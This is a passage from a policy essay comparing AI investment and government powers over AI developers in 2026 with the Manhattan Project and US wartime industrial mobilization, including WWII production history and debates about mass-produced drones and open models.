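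Private companies have passed that level. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) forecast that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle would together invest more than $600 billion in 2026, about $450 billion of it in AI. The 36 per cent increase implies that they invested about $440 billion in 2025. If the AI share was the same that year, about $330 billion went to AI. By this measure, AI investment in 2025 was nearly three times the Manhattan Project's peak, and the forecast for 2026 is nearly four times that peak.

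Those totals include data centres that the companies build abroad. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) estimates that investment in AI data centres, computers and networking equipment in the United States alone was about 0.8 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice the bomb project's peak share. The estimate is approximate because it relies partly on Epoch AI's assumption that any spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend is for AI. It also leaves out researchers' salaries and electricity, whereas the Manhattan Project's total included running costs.

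The war as a whole took far more money than the Manhattan Project. The Congressional Research Service also reports that the project took 1 per cent of federal spending in its peak year. If that was 0.4 per cent of GDP, total federal spending was about 40 per cent of GDP, and most of it went on the war. The 1 and 0.4 per cent figures are rounded, so the true share of GDP could be several points higher or lower.

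| Effort | Share of US GDP | Same share of a $30.5 trillion economy |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| AI infrastructure in the United States, early 2026 | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| All capital spending by the five companies, worldwide, early 2026 | 2% | $610 billion |
| All federal spending in the Manhattan Project's peak year | about 40% | $12.2 trillion |

The third row comes from Klein's *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (2026) and covers warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI.

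People who say that AI needs investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project are therefore asking for less than companies already spend. But American AI investment would have to grow about fiftyfold to match the share of the economy that Washington spent during the wartime mobilization. Even the $1.5 trillion defence budget that Sankar supports would be about 5 per cent of GDP.

AI spending does not all go towards one goal, though. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford existed to make bomb material, while most data centres serve paying customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) found that the companies developing the most advanced models still used less than half of the world's AI computing power in May. Counting only the spending on building AGI would bring the total much closer to the Manhattan Project's.

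### What a national project could build

Berg and Ho wanted to know how large a model the government could train if it pooled the country's AI chips. They assumed strong political support and plenty of money, and did not predict that such a project would happen. Their calculation goes roughly like this:

1. The government spends $244 billion a year for three years. This is 0.8 per cent of GDP, which they give as NASA's share at the height of the Apollo moon programme, and twice the Manhattan Project's.
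2. About 80 per cent of the money buys hardware. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, performs 22 billion operations a second for each dollar it costs, and they expect that figure to improve by 30 per cent a year.
3. The chips train one model for 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, using a less precise kind of arithmetic that doubles the rate. This gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.
4. As a check, they project Nvidia's sales to American customers. By the end of 2027 the country would have chips equal to 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days.
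5. Running all those chips at one site would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average.

Based on the two results, they estimate a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times the largest run known in mid-2025 and 10,000 times GPT-4's. If the budget matched the Manhattan Project's actual share of GDP, the first method's result would halve to about 6 × 10²⁸.

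They expected chips to run short before electricity. The United States already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power in 2027, more than the project would need, and they estimated that enough generating capacity would cost only about $8 billion.

The chip estimate looks reasonable so far. In May 2026 the world had AI chips equal to around 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If about three-quarters were in the United States, as was true of the largest clusters a year earlier, the country had about 15 million. To reach the estimate, it would need to add 12 million by the end of 2027. Companies have been building very quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

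The single site now looks much less likely. The largest data centres in 2026 use about one gigawatt, and the record has doubled every ten months. At that pace it would pass 7.4 gigawatts in early 2029, more than a year late. Berg and Ho chose one site because it was the hardest case, and spreading the training over several would help. But they may have underestimated the power needed. Their figure reduces power to match 40 per cent utilization, yet a chip doing arithmetic at 40 per cent of its top speed can still draw close to full power. At full power, the same chips would need about 18 gigawatts.

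Berg and Ho were probably right that components would be the main bottleneck, but the shortage extends beyond processors. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, as a growing constraint. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it. Groves could put his orders ahead of other customers' at American factories, but an American president has no such authority in South Korea.

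Political conditions have also been less favourable than the estimate assumed. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Defends Data Centers*, reported that voters in the November 2026 elections showed considerable hostility to the rapid construction of data centres. A government that wanted to build several gigawatts of data centre capacity in one place would have to overcome that opposition or hide the project from people living nearby, as Groves did. Harris and Harris think hiding it is impossible.

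The estimate helps answer Ball's question about what the government would add. The government would mainly pool chips that now belong to competitors. Berg and Ho think pooling alone would give the largest project four or five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year, but the companies' customers would lose much of their access to AI for 100 days. Berg and Ho also warn that developers need time for smaller trial runs before a very large one, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

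A government programme could therefore probably speed up AI development, at least for a while, by taking over existing capacity. The Manhattan Project, in contrast, built capacity that no company would have built.

### Who pays, and what stopping would cost

Taxpayers bore the whole cost of the bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a "blank check" in February 1944, knowing little about what it would fund. Contractors such as DuPont did not need to persuade investors that an atomic bomb would make money.

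AI companies increasingly have to persuade investors. Epoch AI calculates that the five big companies' capital spending has been growing by about 70 per cent a year and their operating cash flow by only 23 per cent. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow by June, while Microsoft's would not do so until 2028.

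Companies that want to keep increasing their spending after that point must use their savings, borrow or sell new shares. Alphabet began an $84.75 billion share offering on 1 June, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). The offering was worth about 70 per cent of what a project on the Manhattan scale would cost in a year. Four days later Meta's shares fell by 5 to 7 per cent on a report that it might sell new shares too. Amazon and Nvidia have sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

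None of this means the money is about to run out. All five companies are still profitable, and an August study of Anthropic by Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power. But investors can now slow the effort in a way that nobody outside the government could in 1944. If they lose confidence, construction may slow even if Washington thinks China is close behind.

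Stopping the two efforts would also have very different consequences. If Roosevelt had cancelled the Manhattan Project in 1943, the government would have lost the money it had spent and been left with enormous plants that had little other use. The economy would hardly have suffered, because other war work could have used the labour and materials. The main risk would have been that Germany might get a bomb while the United States had none.

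If all AI construction in the United States ended, spending worth about 0.8 per cent of GDP would disappear. Some of that loss would fall on foreign suppliers, since the country imports many of its AI chips. Tooze reports the view that stopping the AI boom would wreck the American economy, but the direct effect seems too small for that. Klein thinks the boom adds much less to growth than it appears to, although official statistics may miss part of it.

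The indirect effects could be worse. AI infrastructure is now the main source of growth in American private investment, according to Juniewicz, and a sudden halt would hurt shareholders and lenders who had counted on years of expansion. They might then cut their other spending, though it is hard to say by how much.

A government could stop companies from training more powerful models without closing any data centres, because the same chips could go on running existing models for customers. A plutonium plant had no comparable alternative use. A halt to the most advanced training would still disappoint investors, but it would cost much less than ending the whole boom. The Manhattan Project is therefore a poor guide to whether stopping would be easy or ruinous.

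### From war powers to the Defense Production Act

Roosevelt's control of industry rested partly on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. When the Korean War began, Congress used them as a model for the Defense Production Act of 1950. According to *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), Congress has gradually widened the Act's definition of national defence, so presidents have been able to use it for much more than war.

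The Act has also lost some of its original powers. It had seven parts, or titles, in 1950, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) told Congress that four lapsed in 1953. They had let the president requisition property, control prices and wages, settle labour disputes and restrict consumer credit. Three titles remain:

- Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business, require companies to accept contracts, and allocate scarce materials, services and facilities.
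- Title III provides loans, subsidies and guaranteed purchases to help companies produce more.
- Title VII covers definitions and other powers, including the collection of information from industry.

The Manhattan Project used a priority rating called AAA to get supplies before other customers. The DX rating that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted for AI in 2024 would do the same today. Priority ratings are the least controversial use of the Defense Production Act, but they fall well short of wartime control. Berg and Ho suggest that an AI project could use the Act to requisition electricity from nearby power stations. But the Act's title on requisitioning lapsed more than 70 years ago, so the government would have to rely on its allocation powers, which presidents have barely used since the Korean War.

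Wartime mobilization also depended on getting companies to make unfamiliar things, as Saginaw did with guns. Lawyers disagree about whether the Defense Production Act lets a president compel this. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes the former military appeals judge James Baker, who thinks Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to force companies to supply products they do not ordinarily make. Some government agencies think the Act does give the president this power. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Trump used it to prompt General Motors and other companies to make ventilators.

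### Washington's power over AI developers in 2026

President Biden had already used Title VII of the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests, in an order that Trump later revoked. Hegseth threatened a much stronger use of the Act in February 2026, in a dispute with Anthropic, whose contract barred the Pentagon from using its model Claude in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Hegseth gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei until the end of the week to drop these limits. Otherwise the Pentagon would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" and cut ties, or use the Act to make it adapt the model to the military's needs.

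Rozenshtein thinks the legal answer depended on what Hegseth wanted. If he wanted the existing model without the contract's restrictions, the government could argue that it was buying the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the product. If Hegseth wanted the company to retrain Claude, the result would look much more like a new product, and the government's case would be weaker. Rozenshtein also points out that the two threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to the military's supplies while the other treats its model as essential to national defence.

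By Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat to use the Act, Lawfare reported, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, with a six-month transition. The designation essentially barred the company from federal contracts, although many agencies kept using Claude, and the dispute went to court (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*).

On 12 June the government went further, using a different law. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models anywhere in the world. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because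 it could not check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

The government did not publish the letter. Anthropic said officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards, and called the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the legal basis was most likely the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department often uses that law to tell chip makers privately that they need a licence to sell to particular Chinese customers. The department had never used the law so broadly, or to control who could use an AI model. The Harvard Law Review adds that the Trump administration had itself withdrawn a Biden-era rule that would have created a clearer category for controlling model weights.

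The timing makes it easy to confuse the two laws. Trump invoked the Defense Production Act a day before the letter to get more munitions because weapons production was limited, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The Commerce Department restricted an AI company using export controls, not that Act.

The June letter has one wartime parallel, since the War Production Board also ordered companies to stop supplying civilians. But the board wanted their factories for war work, whereas the Commerce Department did not ask Anthropic to make anything instead. The department was trying to keep a technology out of foreign hands, which is closer to Cold War policy.

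The government has also gained influence over models before their release. On 2 June Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit their most capable models for review, while stating that nothing in the order authorized "mandatory governmental licensing". *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) describes how officials shaped the release of two leading models within weeks. By August the administration had reportedly finished a framework for these reviews but would not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls it voluntary "in name only". Gibbons worries that the heads of AI companies alone decide what to release, but that has been less true since June.

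The Act came up again in November, after Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia. Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders reportedly discussed using it to pressure the company's board to reinstate him. The law gives the president no power to choose a company's chief executive, but one official suggested that it could force Nvidia to do more military work at lower profit, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. The Pentagon told Cook (2026) that the discussions "never happened" (*Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). Huang returned, and Trump said he had persuaded the board himself.

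In 2026, officials openly threatened to use the Defense Production Act against one AI developer and may have considered using it against a chip maker, but they do not appear to have invoked it against either. They got much of what they wanted through contracts, export controls and private pressure. Rozenshtein had expected this in February, writing that Hegseth only needed a threat credible enough to change behaviour.

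This power is considerable, but it differs from Groves's. Groves decided what the project would build and when, and he could order the plants to do it. In 2026 the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the White House have acted separately, mostly to decide who may use models that companies had already designed. Clark and Zhang were right that the government does not own the leading models, but the events in June showed that a company can lose permission to sell a model it owns. On command, the Manhattan Project comparison holds insofar as the government can override a company's wishes for national security, but the government does not direct the work as Groves did.

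The AI effort resembles wartime mobilization more in law than in practice. Most of the Defense Production Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but in December the Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026) set out new procedures for using Title I to secure energy supplies. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion under the Act for 2027, including money for chemicals, minerals and munitions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A wartime production board would have had similar concerns, but the sum is only about 0.1 per cent of GDP.

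A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it in April by 41 votes to none. Under the bill, a president would have to declare an emergency before putting AI companies under wartime priorities. This would not be much of an obstacle, since the president makes that declaration.

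## Whether mass production won the war, and who could repeat it

Advocates of a new arsenal of democracy, such as Sankar and Hegseth, assume that American factories won the Second World War and that the country could do it again. Historians mostly agree that production mattered a great deal, but disagree about who deserves the credit and how the output led to victory. A repeat is much more doubtful, since China now has several of the advantages that the United States had in 1940.

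### What the factories made

| Country | Aircraft, 1939 | Aircraft, 1944 | Tanks and self-propelled guns, whole war | Merchant ships, whole war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,141 | 96,318 | about 108,000 | about 34 million tons |
| Soviet Union | 10,382 | 40,246 | about 120,000 | very few |
| Germany | 8,295 | 39,807 | about 67,000 | very few |
| Japan | 4,467 | 28,180 | about 4,500 | about 4 million tons |

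In 1939 American factories built fewer than half as many aircraft as Japanese factories did. In 1944 they built about 40 per cent more than Germany and Japan together, including thousands of four-engined bombers. American shipyards launched roughly eight times Japan's merchant tonnage. But the Soviet Union built more tanks than the United States, even after the German invasion had overrun much of its industry.

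Gropman writes in *Industrial Mobilization* that at its peak in late 1943 and early 1944, the United States made nearly as many munitions as all its allies and enemies combined. He attributes this to plentiful raw materials, a large skilled workforce and the oceans that kept bombers away, and denies that it was a miracle. He thinks Germany became at least as productive as the United States once it stopped counting on a quick war.

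American output also started from a low point, because the Depression had left factories idle. *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker, 2025), a study of wartime munitions, reports Gropman's finding that American industry had grown at a similar pace in peacetime, between 1921 and 1925.

Hacker also cites the economist Raymond Goldsmith, whose 1946 comparison of the main combatants found that a fully mobilized country's munitions output was roughly proportional to the size of its prewar industry, measured as the industrial workforce multiplied by its productivity. By that rule, Americans had much more reason for optimism in 1940 than they have today.

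### Sherman tanks and Tiger tanks

The American Sherman tank is the usual example of quantity beating quality. The United States built about 49,000 Shermans, while Germany built about 1,350 original Tigers and 6,000 Panthers. Both German tanks had thicker frontal armour and more powerful guns than the standard Sherman. Discover's *“Good Enough” Tanks Won WWII* draws on the military historian Steven Zaloga, who argues that "quantity has a quality all its own". The article presents the Sherman's success as a lesson for future wars.

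The Sherman was more reliable than its rivals, though, which was an important advantage. Germany had 200 Panthers at the start of the battle of Kursk in July 1943, and two days later fewer than 50 could still fight, mainly because of mechanical failures. Bing West cites that figure in a February 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution as evidence that superior numbers win, but it is at least as good evidence that Germany sent an unfinished tank into battle.

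The Allies also improved their mass-produced tank when it was not good enough. The British put a much stronger gun into some Shermans to make the Firefly, which could destroy Tigers and Panthers, as Forces News' *Quantity not quality tipped to be the winning factor in modern conflict* points out. Germany could not simply have copied the American approach, because it was short of fuel and trained crews, and a much larger fleet of cheap tanks might have sat unused.

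West's comparison for Kursk exaggerates the Soviet advantage in numbers. He sets 24,000 Soviet T-34 tanks built in 1943 against 1,800 German Panthers, a ratio of 13 to 1, but the Panther was only one of Germany's tanks. Germany built more than 12,000 armoured vehicles that year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, so the Soviet advantage was nearer two to one.

West's example of Germany's flying weapons is more useful, though it doesn't entirely support him. The V-2 rocket cost about a hundred times as much as the simpler V-1 flying bomb and carried a smaller warhead. West calls the V-2 a huge waste, which seems right. But Germany launched more than 9,500 V-1s at Britain, and they didn't change the outcome of the war either. The British learned to stop 90 per cent of them, and a cheap weapon is useful in large numbers only if enough get past the defences.

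### Business leaders or public money

Arthur Herman's *Freedom's Forge*, which has influenced Sankar, credits business leaders such as Knudsen with the production boom. Herman attributes the boom to "the miracle of mass production" rather than to government orders or national urgency. American companies already knew how to make complicated things quickly. In 1939 the country built almost three million cars and, by Herman's account, produced more steel, aluminium, oil and cars than all the other great powers combined.

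Mark Wilson, a historian at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, puts much more weight on the government. In *Destructive Creation* (2016), he describes business and government as reluctant and often bitter partners. The government paid for new plants and leased them to companies. It controlled prices, taxed excess profits, reopened contracts to recover profits it considered too high, and sometimes seized factories.

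The figures support Wilson on who took the financial risk. Hacker writes that by the end of the war the government had spent $12.7 billion on about 1,600 new factories. Total investment in new capacity was $25 billion to $27 billion, nearly three-quarters of the value of everything American manufacturers owned in 1939, from buildings to machines. When the war ended, the government owned about a quarter of the country's manufacturing capital.

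Companies had good reason to hesitate, because an explosives plant would be worth little in peacetime. Synthetic rubber was also too risky for private investors, so the government paid for that industry after Japan cut off natural rubber from Asia. Econlib cites the economic historian Alexander Field, who counts 51 government-owned rubber plants and notes that chemists had understood the process for at least two decades. As with the bomb, public money worked best when the basic science was already known.

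Wilson also helps to explain why Herman's version is so popular. Industry campaigned during the war to advertise its own contribution and play down the government's, according to UNC Charlotte's *Historian's Book Offers Fresh Look at Business Role in World War II* (2017). Technology companies that now invoke the wartime factories are partly repeating that campaign's account.

Wilson's argument has weaknesses too. In a review of Wilson's book *Destructive Creation*, Duncan (2017) objects that business leaders ran several wartime agencies and that large firms dominated the main contracts. General Motors and DuPont also found ways to reduce their excess profits tax. Duncan doubts that the wartime methods would suit peacetime problems such as healthcare, because the wartime economy had one overriding purpose, to produce a great many weapons.

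A comparison with Britain suggests that Herman and Wilson each describe part of the same system, in which public money paid for the factories and the chance of profit encouraged managers to use them well. Both governments owned arms plants and hired companies to run them. Britain paid those companies a fixed fee, while the United States paid them for each unit they produced. Officials in both countries thought this difference helped explain why American plants produced so much more.

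The wartime record therefore supports today's technology companies less than they suggest. It backs their case for large orders and for letting engineers change a design. But Roosevelt's government also owned factories, capped prices and took back profits, and the companies are not asking for any of that.

### Planes and ships against land battles

Phillips O'Brien asks a different question in *How the War Was Won* (2015), which is where all this equipment did its work. He argues that air and sea power won the war, and that famous land battles such as Stalingrad and Kursk did not. The economic historian Mark Harrison had long emphasized the fighting in the east. Harrison (2015), in *World War II*, reviews O'Brien's book and sets out how much of each country's arms production went to aircraft, ships and their weapons:

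| Country | Period | Share for air and naval war |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1944 | 83.2% |
| United States | Late 1943 | 73.7% |
| Germany | July 1944 | 65.2% |
| United Kingdom | December 1943 | 65.1% |
| Soviet Union | 1944 | 32.8% |

Even Germany, while fighting a huge land war against the Soviet Union, put only about a third of its arms production into its ground forces. O'Brien also finds that land battles destroyed little equipment relative to production. Germany lost about 350 armoured vehicles during the ten worst days at Kursk, equal to about 11 days of production at the 1943 rate. West puts the losses for the whole operation at 1,612, but German factories could have replaced even those in less than two months.

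In O'Brien's account, the Allies destroyed more than half of the Axis countries' equipment before it reached a traditional battlefield. Bombing and blockade kept materials from factories, so some weapons were never built. Others sank on the way to the front or had no fuel to move. West notes that German aviation fuel fell by more than 90 per cent in six months once American bombers attacked oil targets in large numbers.

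Harrison accepts much of this but thinks O'Brien goes too far. Germany lost 800,000 men at Stalingrad, whom a count of tanks leaves out. Armies also had to take territory before the war could end. A Soviet collapse would have made the war in the Atlantic and Pacific far harder. Harrison thinks each country divided its resources between planes, ships and soldiers according to its own needs, so no single front decided the war.

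Harrison's compromise is more convincing than either extreme. In it, production still matters a great deal, but a country's chances also depend on keeping its factories working, getting weapons to where it needs them and stopping the enemy from doing the same. The United States and Britain had a great advantage here because they could bomb German factories, while Detroit was beyond the range of German bombers.

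### How long it took

American planners before the war thought industry would need 18 months to mobilize. Hacker finds that it took more than two and a half years to reach peak production, not counting a long head start from foreign orders. In 1938 Britain and France were buying American aircraft, and their orders were five times as large as those of the US armed forces. They also paid for some new engine factories. Production peaked in 1943 and 1944, about five years after those 1938 orders.

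The United States put off its most intense campaigns until it had enough equipment, which it could do only because Britain, the Soviet Union and China kept fighting. A country whose allies were collapsing within weeks could not have waited.

Historians disagree about whether prewar planning helped. Gropman calls the plans thin and counts four mobilization agencies that failed before Pearl Harbor. But Hacker (2025), in *How the Arsenal of Democracy Can Get Back on its Feet*, writes that over 90 per cent of wartime ordnance contracts went to companies the Army had surveyed between the wars. Winchester thought its early work with the Army had saved a year in expanding production of a rifle. It seems that the Army's factory visits helped even though the plans for running the economy failed.

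This is some of the best wartime evidence for people who want to rearm now. Sankar and Hegseth are right that a country can't wait until a war begins to order what it needs. But the evidence also suggests that a quick American recovery is unlikely, because the country had far more spare industrial capacity in 1940 than it has today.

### The same conditions today

Four conditions did much to make the American effort possible. The United States now meets them less well than it did during the war, and China meets some of them better.

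| Condition | United States, around 1940 | United States today | China today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle capacity | Large, after the Depression | Little in arms production | Large in several industries |
| World's largest manufacturing base | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety from attack | Almost complete on the mainland | Much weaker | Weak in a Pacific war |
| State purchasing | Enormous once mobilization began | Large, but small beside wartime levels | The state can direct many large firms |

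In 1939 American steel mills made less than half as much steel as they had ten years earlier, and millions of people were looking for work. At first, the government could put the idle mills and workers to use without taking much from consumers. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a study of how wartime factories switched products, finds that the American defence industry can't expand quickly enough for a major war. China has more steel mills, shipyards and car plants than its own customers need. This spare capacity worries its trading partners, and it would be useful to its armed forces in a war.

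In the late 1930s the United States made almost a third of the world's manufactured goods. China's share today is similar, at a little under 30 per cent by value, while the American share is around 17 per cent. Asia Times cites United Nations figures that put China's share at 6 per cent in 2000.

Goldsmith's rule multiplies a country's industrial workforce by its productivity, which gives its industrial output. By this measure, a fully mobilized China could make well over one and a half times as many munitions as the United States. Even that may be too low, because many goods cost less in China, so the dollar figures understate how much it produces. But a country that makes a lot of furniture and clothing can't necessarily make good jet engines. The rule is only a rough guide for modern weapons, which need specialized parts that few factories can supply.

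Shipbuilding is the clearest case. Chinese yards now build more than half of the world's commercial tonnage. The United States built 5 per cent of the world's ocean-going commercial ships in the 1970s and builds less than 0.2 per cent now, according to the Center for International Maritime Security. A country with busy commercial yards can turn some of them over to warships and repairs, as the United States did in the 1940s, but the United States would now have much less commercial capacity to convert.

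The American mainland was almost entirely safe from attack during the war. Hacker warns that cyberattacks, sabotage and missiles could now disrupt factories anywhere in the country. But China would probably be more exposed in a war over Taiwan. Many of its factories and shipyards lie along the coast closest to the fighting, and it imports most of its oil, much of it by sea. The wartime United States produced about two-thirds of the world's oil. China's oil supply looks more like that of wartime Japan, whose economy broke down when American submarines sank its tankers.

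**State purchasing.** The wartime United States devoted about 40 per cent of its output to the war. West puts planned American spending on ships, aircraft, missiles and drones at about 0.6 per cent of GDP a year, compared with 2.5 per cent in the Reagan years. China's government can give orders to large state-owned companies more easily. Hacker cautions that Beijing might still use its industry badly, by making the wrong weapons or adapting too slowly during a war.

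### Whether China has the American role

In Noahpinion's *People are realizing that the Arsenal of Democracy is gone*, the economics writer Noah Smith says that "arsenal of democracy" properly refers more to how much a country could produce in a long war than to the weapons it has today. By that measure, China has the stronger claim to be the arsenal, although it is not a democracy. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025), in the Texas National Security Review, similarly blames America's declining ability to deter China on industry's failure to produce at a large enough scale rather than on a lack of invention.

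The role reversal isn't complete. The United States still has the world's second-largest manufacturing industry, with an output of about $2.5 trillion a year. DTN's *An Urban's Rural View* (2024), a column for farmers, says the country is not as far behind China as Japan was behind the United States in the 1940s. The United States also has rich industrial allies. Hacker thinks together they rival China on many measures, but their help would depend on keeping sea routes open.

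China's position also differs from America's in 1940 because China would be fighting close to home. Its factories would be easier to hit, but its ships and missiles would have a much shorter distance to travel. The United States would have to carry its weapons across the Pacific, as it did in the 1940s, but with far fewer merchant ships than it had then.

Advocates of mobilization can accept nearly all of this, and Sankar often says that China has more factories. Their comparison then becomes a reasonable argument for rebuilding American industry. But it doesn't show that the United States would win another production contest, and it suggests avoiding a long war with China if possible. Hacker concludes that the arsenal of democracy is more useful "as an aspiration than as a model".

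### Cheap machines and better ones

Some authors now apply the wartime lesson about quantity to weapons that use AI. The most detailed argument comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that often works for the Pentagon. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends that American forces use AI in ways that "leverage mass", along with deception and other methods.

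Their wartime example is the German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes how they compared it with the American P-51 Mustang using Lanchester's square law, a formula from the First World War era. Under this law, a force's strength is each aircraft's effectiveness multiplied by the square of the number of aircraft. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets.

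They estimate that the jet was nine times as lethal as the Mustang. Since three squared is nine, three times as many Mustangs would match it. ScienceBlog applies the same sum to a future battle between 300 excellent jets and 950 cheap drones:

- The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000.
- The drones' strength is 1 × 950², or 902,500.

The drones win, with about 300 left. They might also be the cheaper force. The RAND team estimates that China's J-20, a modern crewed jet, would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. At that ratio, 950 drones would cost about as much as 200 J-20s.

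AI matters to this argument because it can replace the pilot. An aircraft without a pilot needs no ejection seat or life support, and nobody has to train for years to fly it. Armed forces could store thousands of these aircraft and test a few occasionally, much as they do with missiles. In the past, a country that chose quantity over quality usually had to spend more overall to defeat an enemy with better weapons. The RAND team thinks that may no longer be true.

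The result depends on all the drones being able to fight at once. If they arrived a few at a time and fought the jets one against one, numbers would not be squared when calculating each side's strength. The jets' strength would be 9 × 300, or 2,700, against 950 for the drones, and the jets would win easily. Real battles fall between these two cases. A cheap drone might also lack the range to reach the battle, which matters more to the United States in the western Pacific than to China.

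West makes the same argument with less mathematics. He points to American destroyers that fire $2 million interceptors at $50,000 drones, and warns that the United States may be repeating Germany's mistake with the V-2. His figure of $90 million for each missile fired from a $3 billion destroyer is misleading, because it assumes that the ship fires one load of missiles and is never used again. But the interceptors still cost 40 times as much as the drones, which is a real problem.

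*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that the side that can make its enemy spend more on each exchange will gain an advantage over time, and that cheap drones with fairly simple AI are good at this. It concludes that rules aimed at the largest and most expensive models would miss many of the systems that armies are most likely to use as weapons. That is a fair criticism of relying only on such rules, but the largest models could still do harm by helping with cyberattacks or drone design.

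If this argument is right, AI makes factories more important, because someone still has to build the airframes, motors and batteries, and China is very good at that. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that a superintelligence might design a complete missile defence but could not build it faster than a country's industry allowed. They also note that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany made better use of it in the Second.

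### What mass means for AI models

Other writers apply the idea of mass production to AI models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (July 2026) reported that Chinese laboratories were taking over the market for cheap, adaptable models and might turn America's best models into expensive niche products. Fortune (2026) described China's approach as "industrializing the use of AI". By March, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

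The satirical Chinese blog FuneralAI reverses the American comparison. It borrows Mao Zedong's theory of protracted war, which he set out in 1938 to explain how a weaker China could outlast Japan. In the blog's version, the American AI industry is the stronger invader and China's open models are the resistance, trading space for time. Chinese-made chips take the place of Mao's rural bases, and would let China's laboratories keep working without Nvidia.

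FuneralAI makes a serious economic argument beneath its jokes. It calls large language models "basically a kind of manufacturing", in which efficiency is everything. It predicts that fairly small models will do 90 per cent of the work and that customers will pay for the largest ones only when a task is especially hard. One small version of Qwen already runs on graphics cards made for home computers. But the blog admits that China's best models were a full generation behind Anthropic's Fable 5, and that the American companies might pull further ahead.

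An AI model, unlike a tank, costs almost nothing to copy. The second Sherman took nearly as much steel and labour as the first, so producing 1,000 tanks required the factory capacity to build each one. Training a model is very expensive, but the developer can then copy the file as often as it likes. Running the copies also costs money because each needs chips and electricity, so the number of AI agents a country can use depends mainly on its compute. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) makes this point about hackers and the people defending against them. Copying also lets an improvement or a flaw reach every user almost at once, whereas the Army needed time to convert its old Shermans into Fireflies.

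This makes it risky to apply Lanchester's law to models. A thousand copies of a weak model can search a thousand documents faster than one strong model. But they may never solve a problem that is too hard for any one of them, and if they produce a thousand different answers, somebody has to find out which is right. Quantity helps most when people can divide the work or check the results easily, and on other tasks a better model may be more useful than any number of worse ones.

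Quality is also harder to keep from a rival than it was in the 1940s, when a German factory that wanted to copy the Sherman tank still had to build it. The Modern War Institute estimates that open models are only three months behind the best ones, so an army that can wait that long can download something nearly as good.

The advantage in mass production depends on the product. China is in the stronger position for drones, ships and shells. The United States has a large lead in compute, so there its position is more like the one it held in 1940. American limits on chip sales to China have something in common with O'Brien's air and sea war, since they are meant to prevent Chinese AI capacity from being built. But the United States relies on Taiwan for most of its best chips, and Roosevelt never had to depend on factories so close to the enemy.

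## Whether there is a rival racing for the same goal

Every version of the Manhattan Project argument depends on there being a rival that is close behind and wants the same thing. In the 1940s the Americans thought Germany was that rival, and they didn't find out they were wrong until late 1944. China's AI companies are only months behind America's, but it is much less clear that China's government wants what the advocates of an American AGI project want.

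### The German bomb

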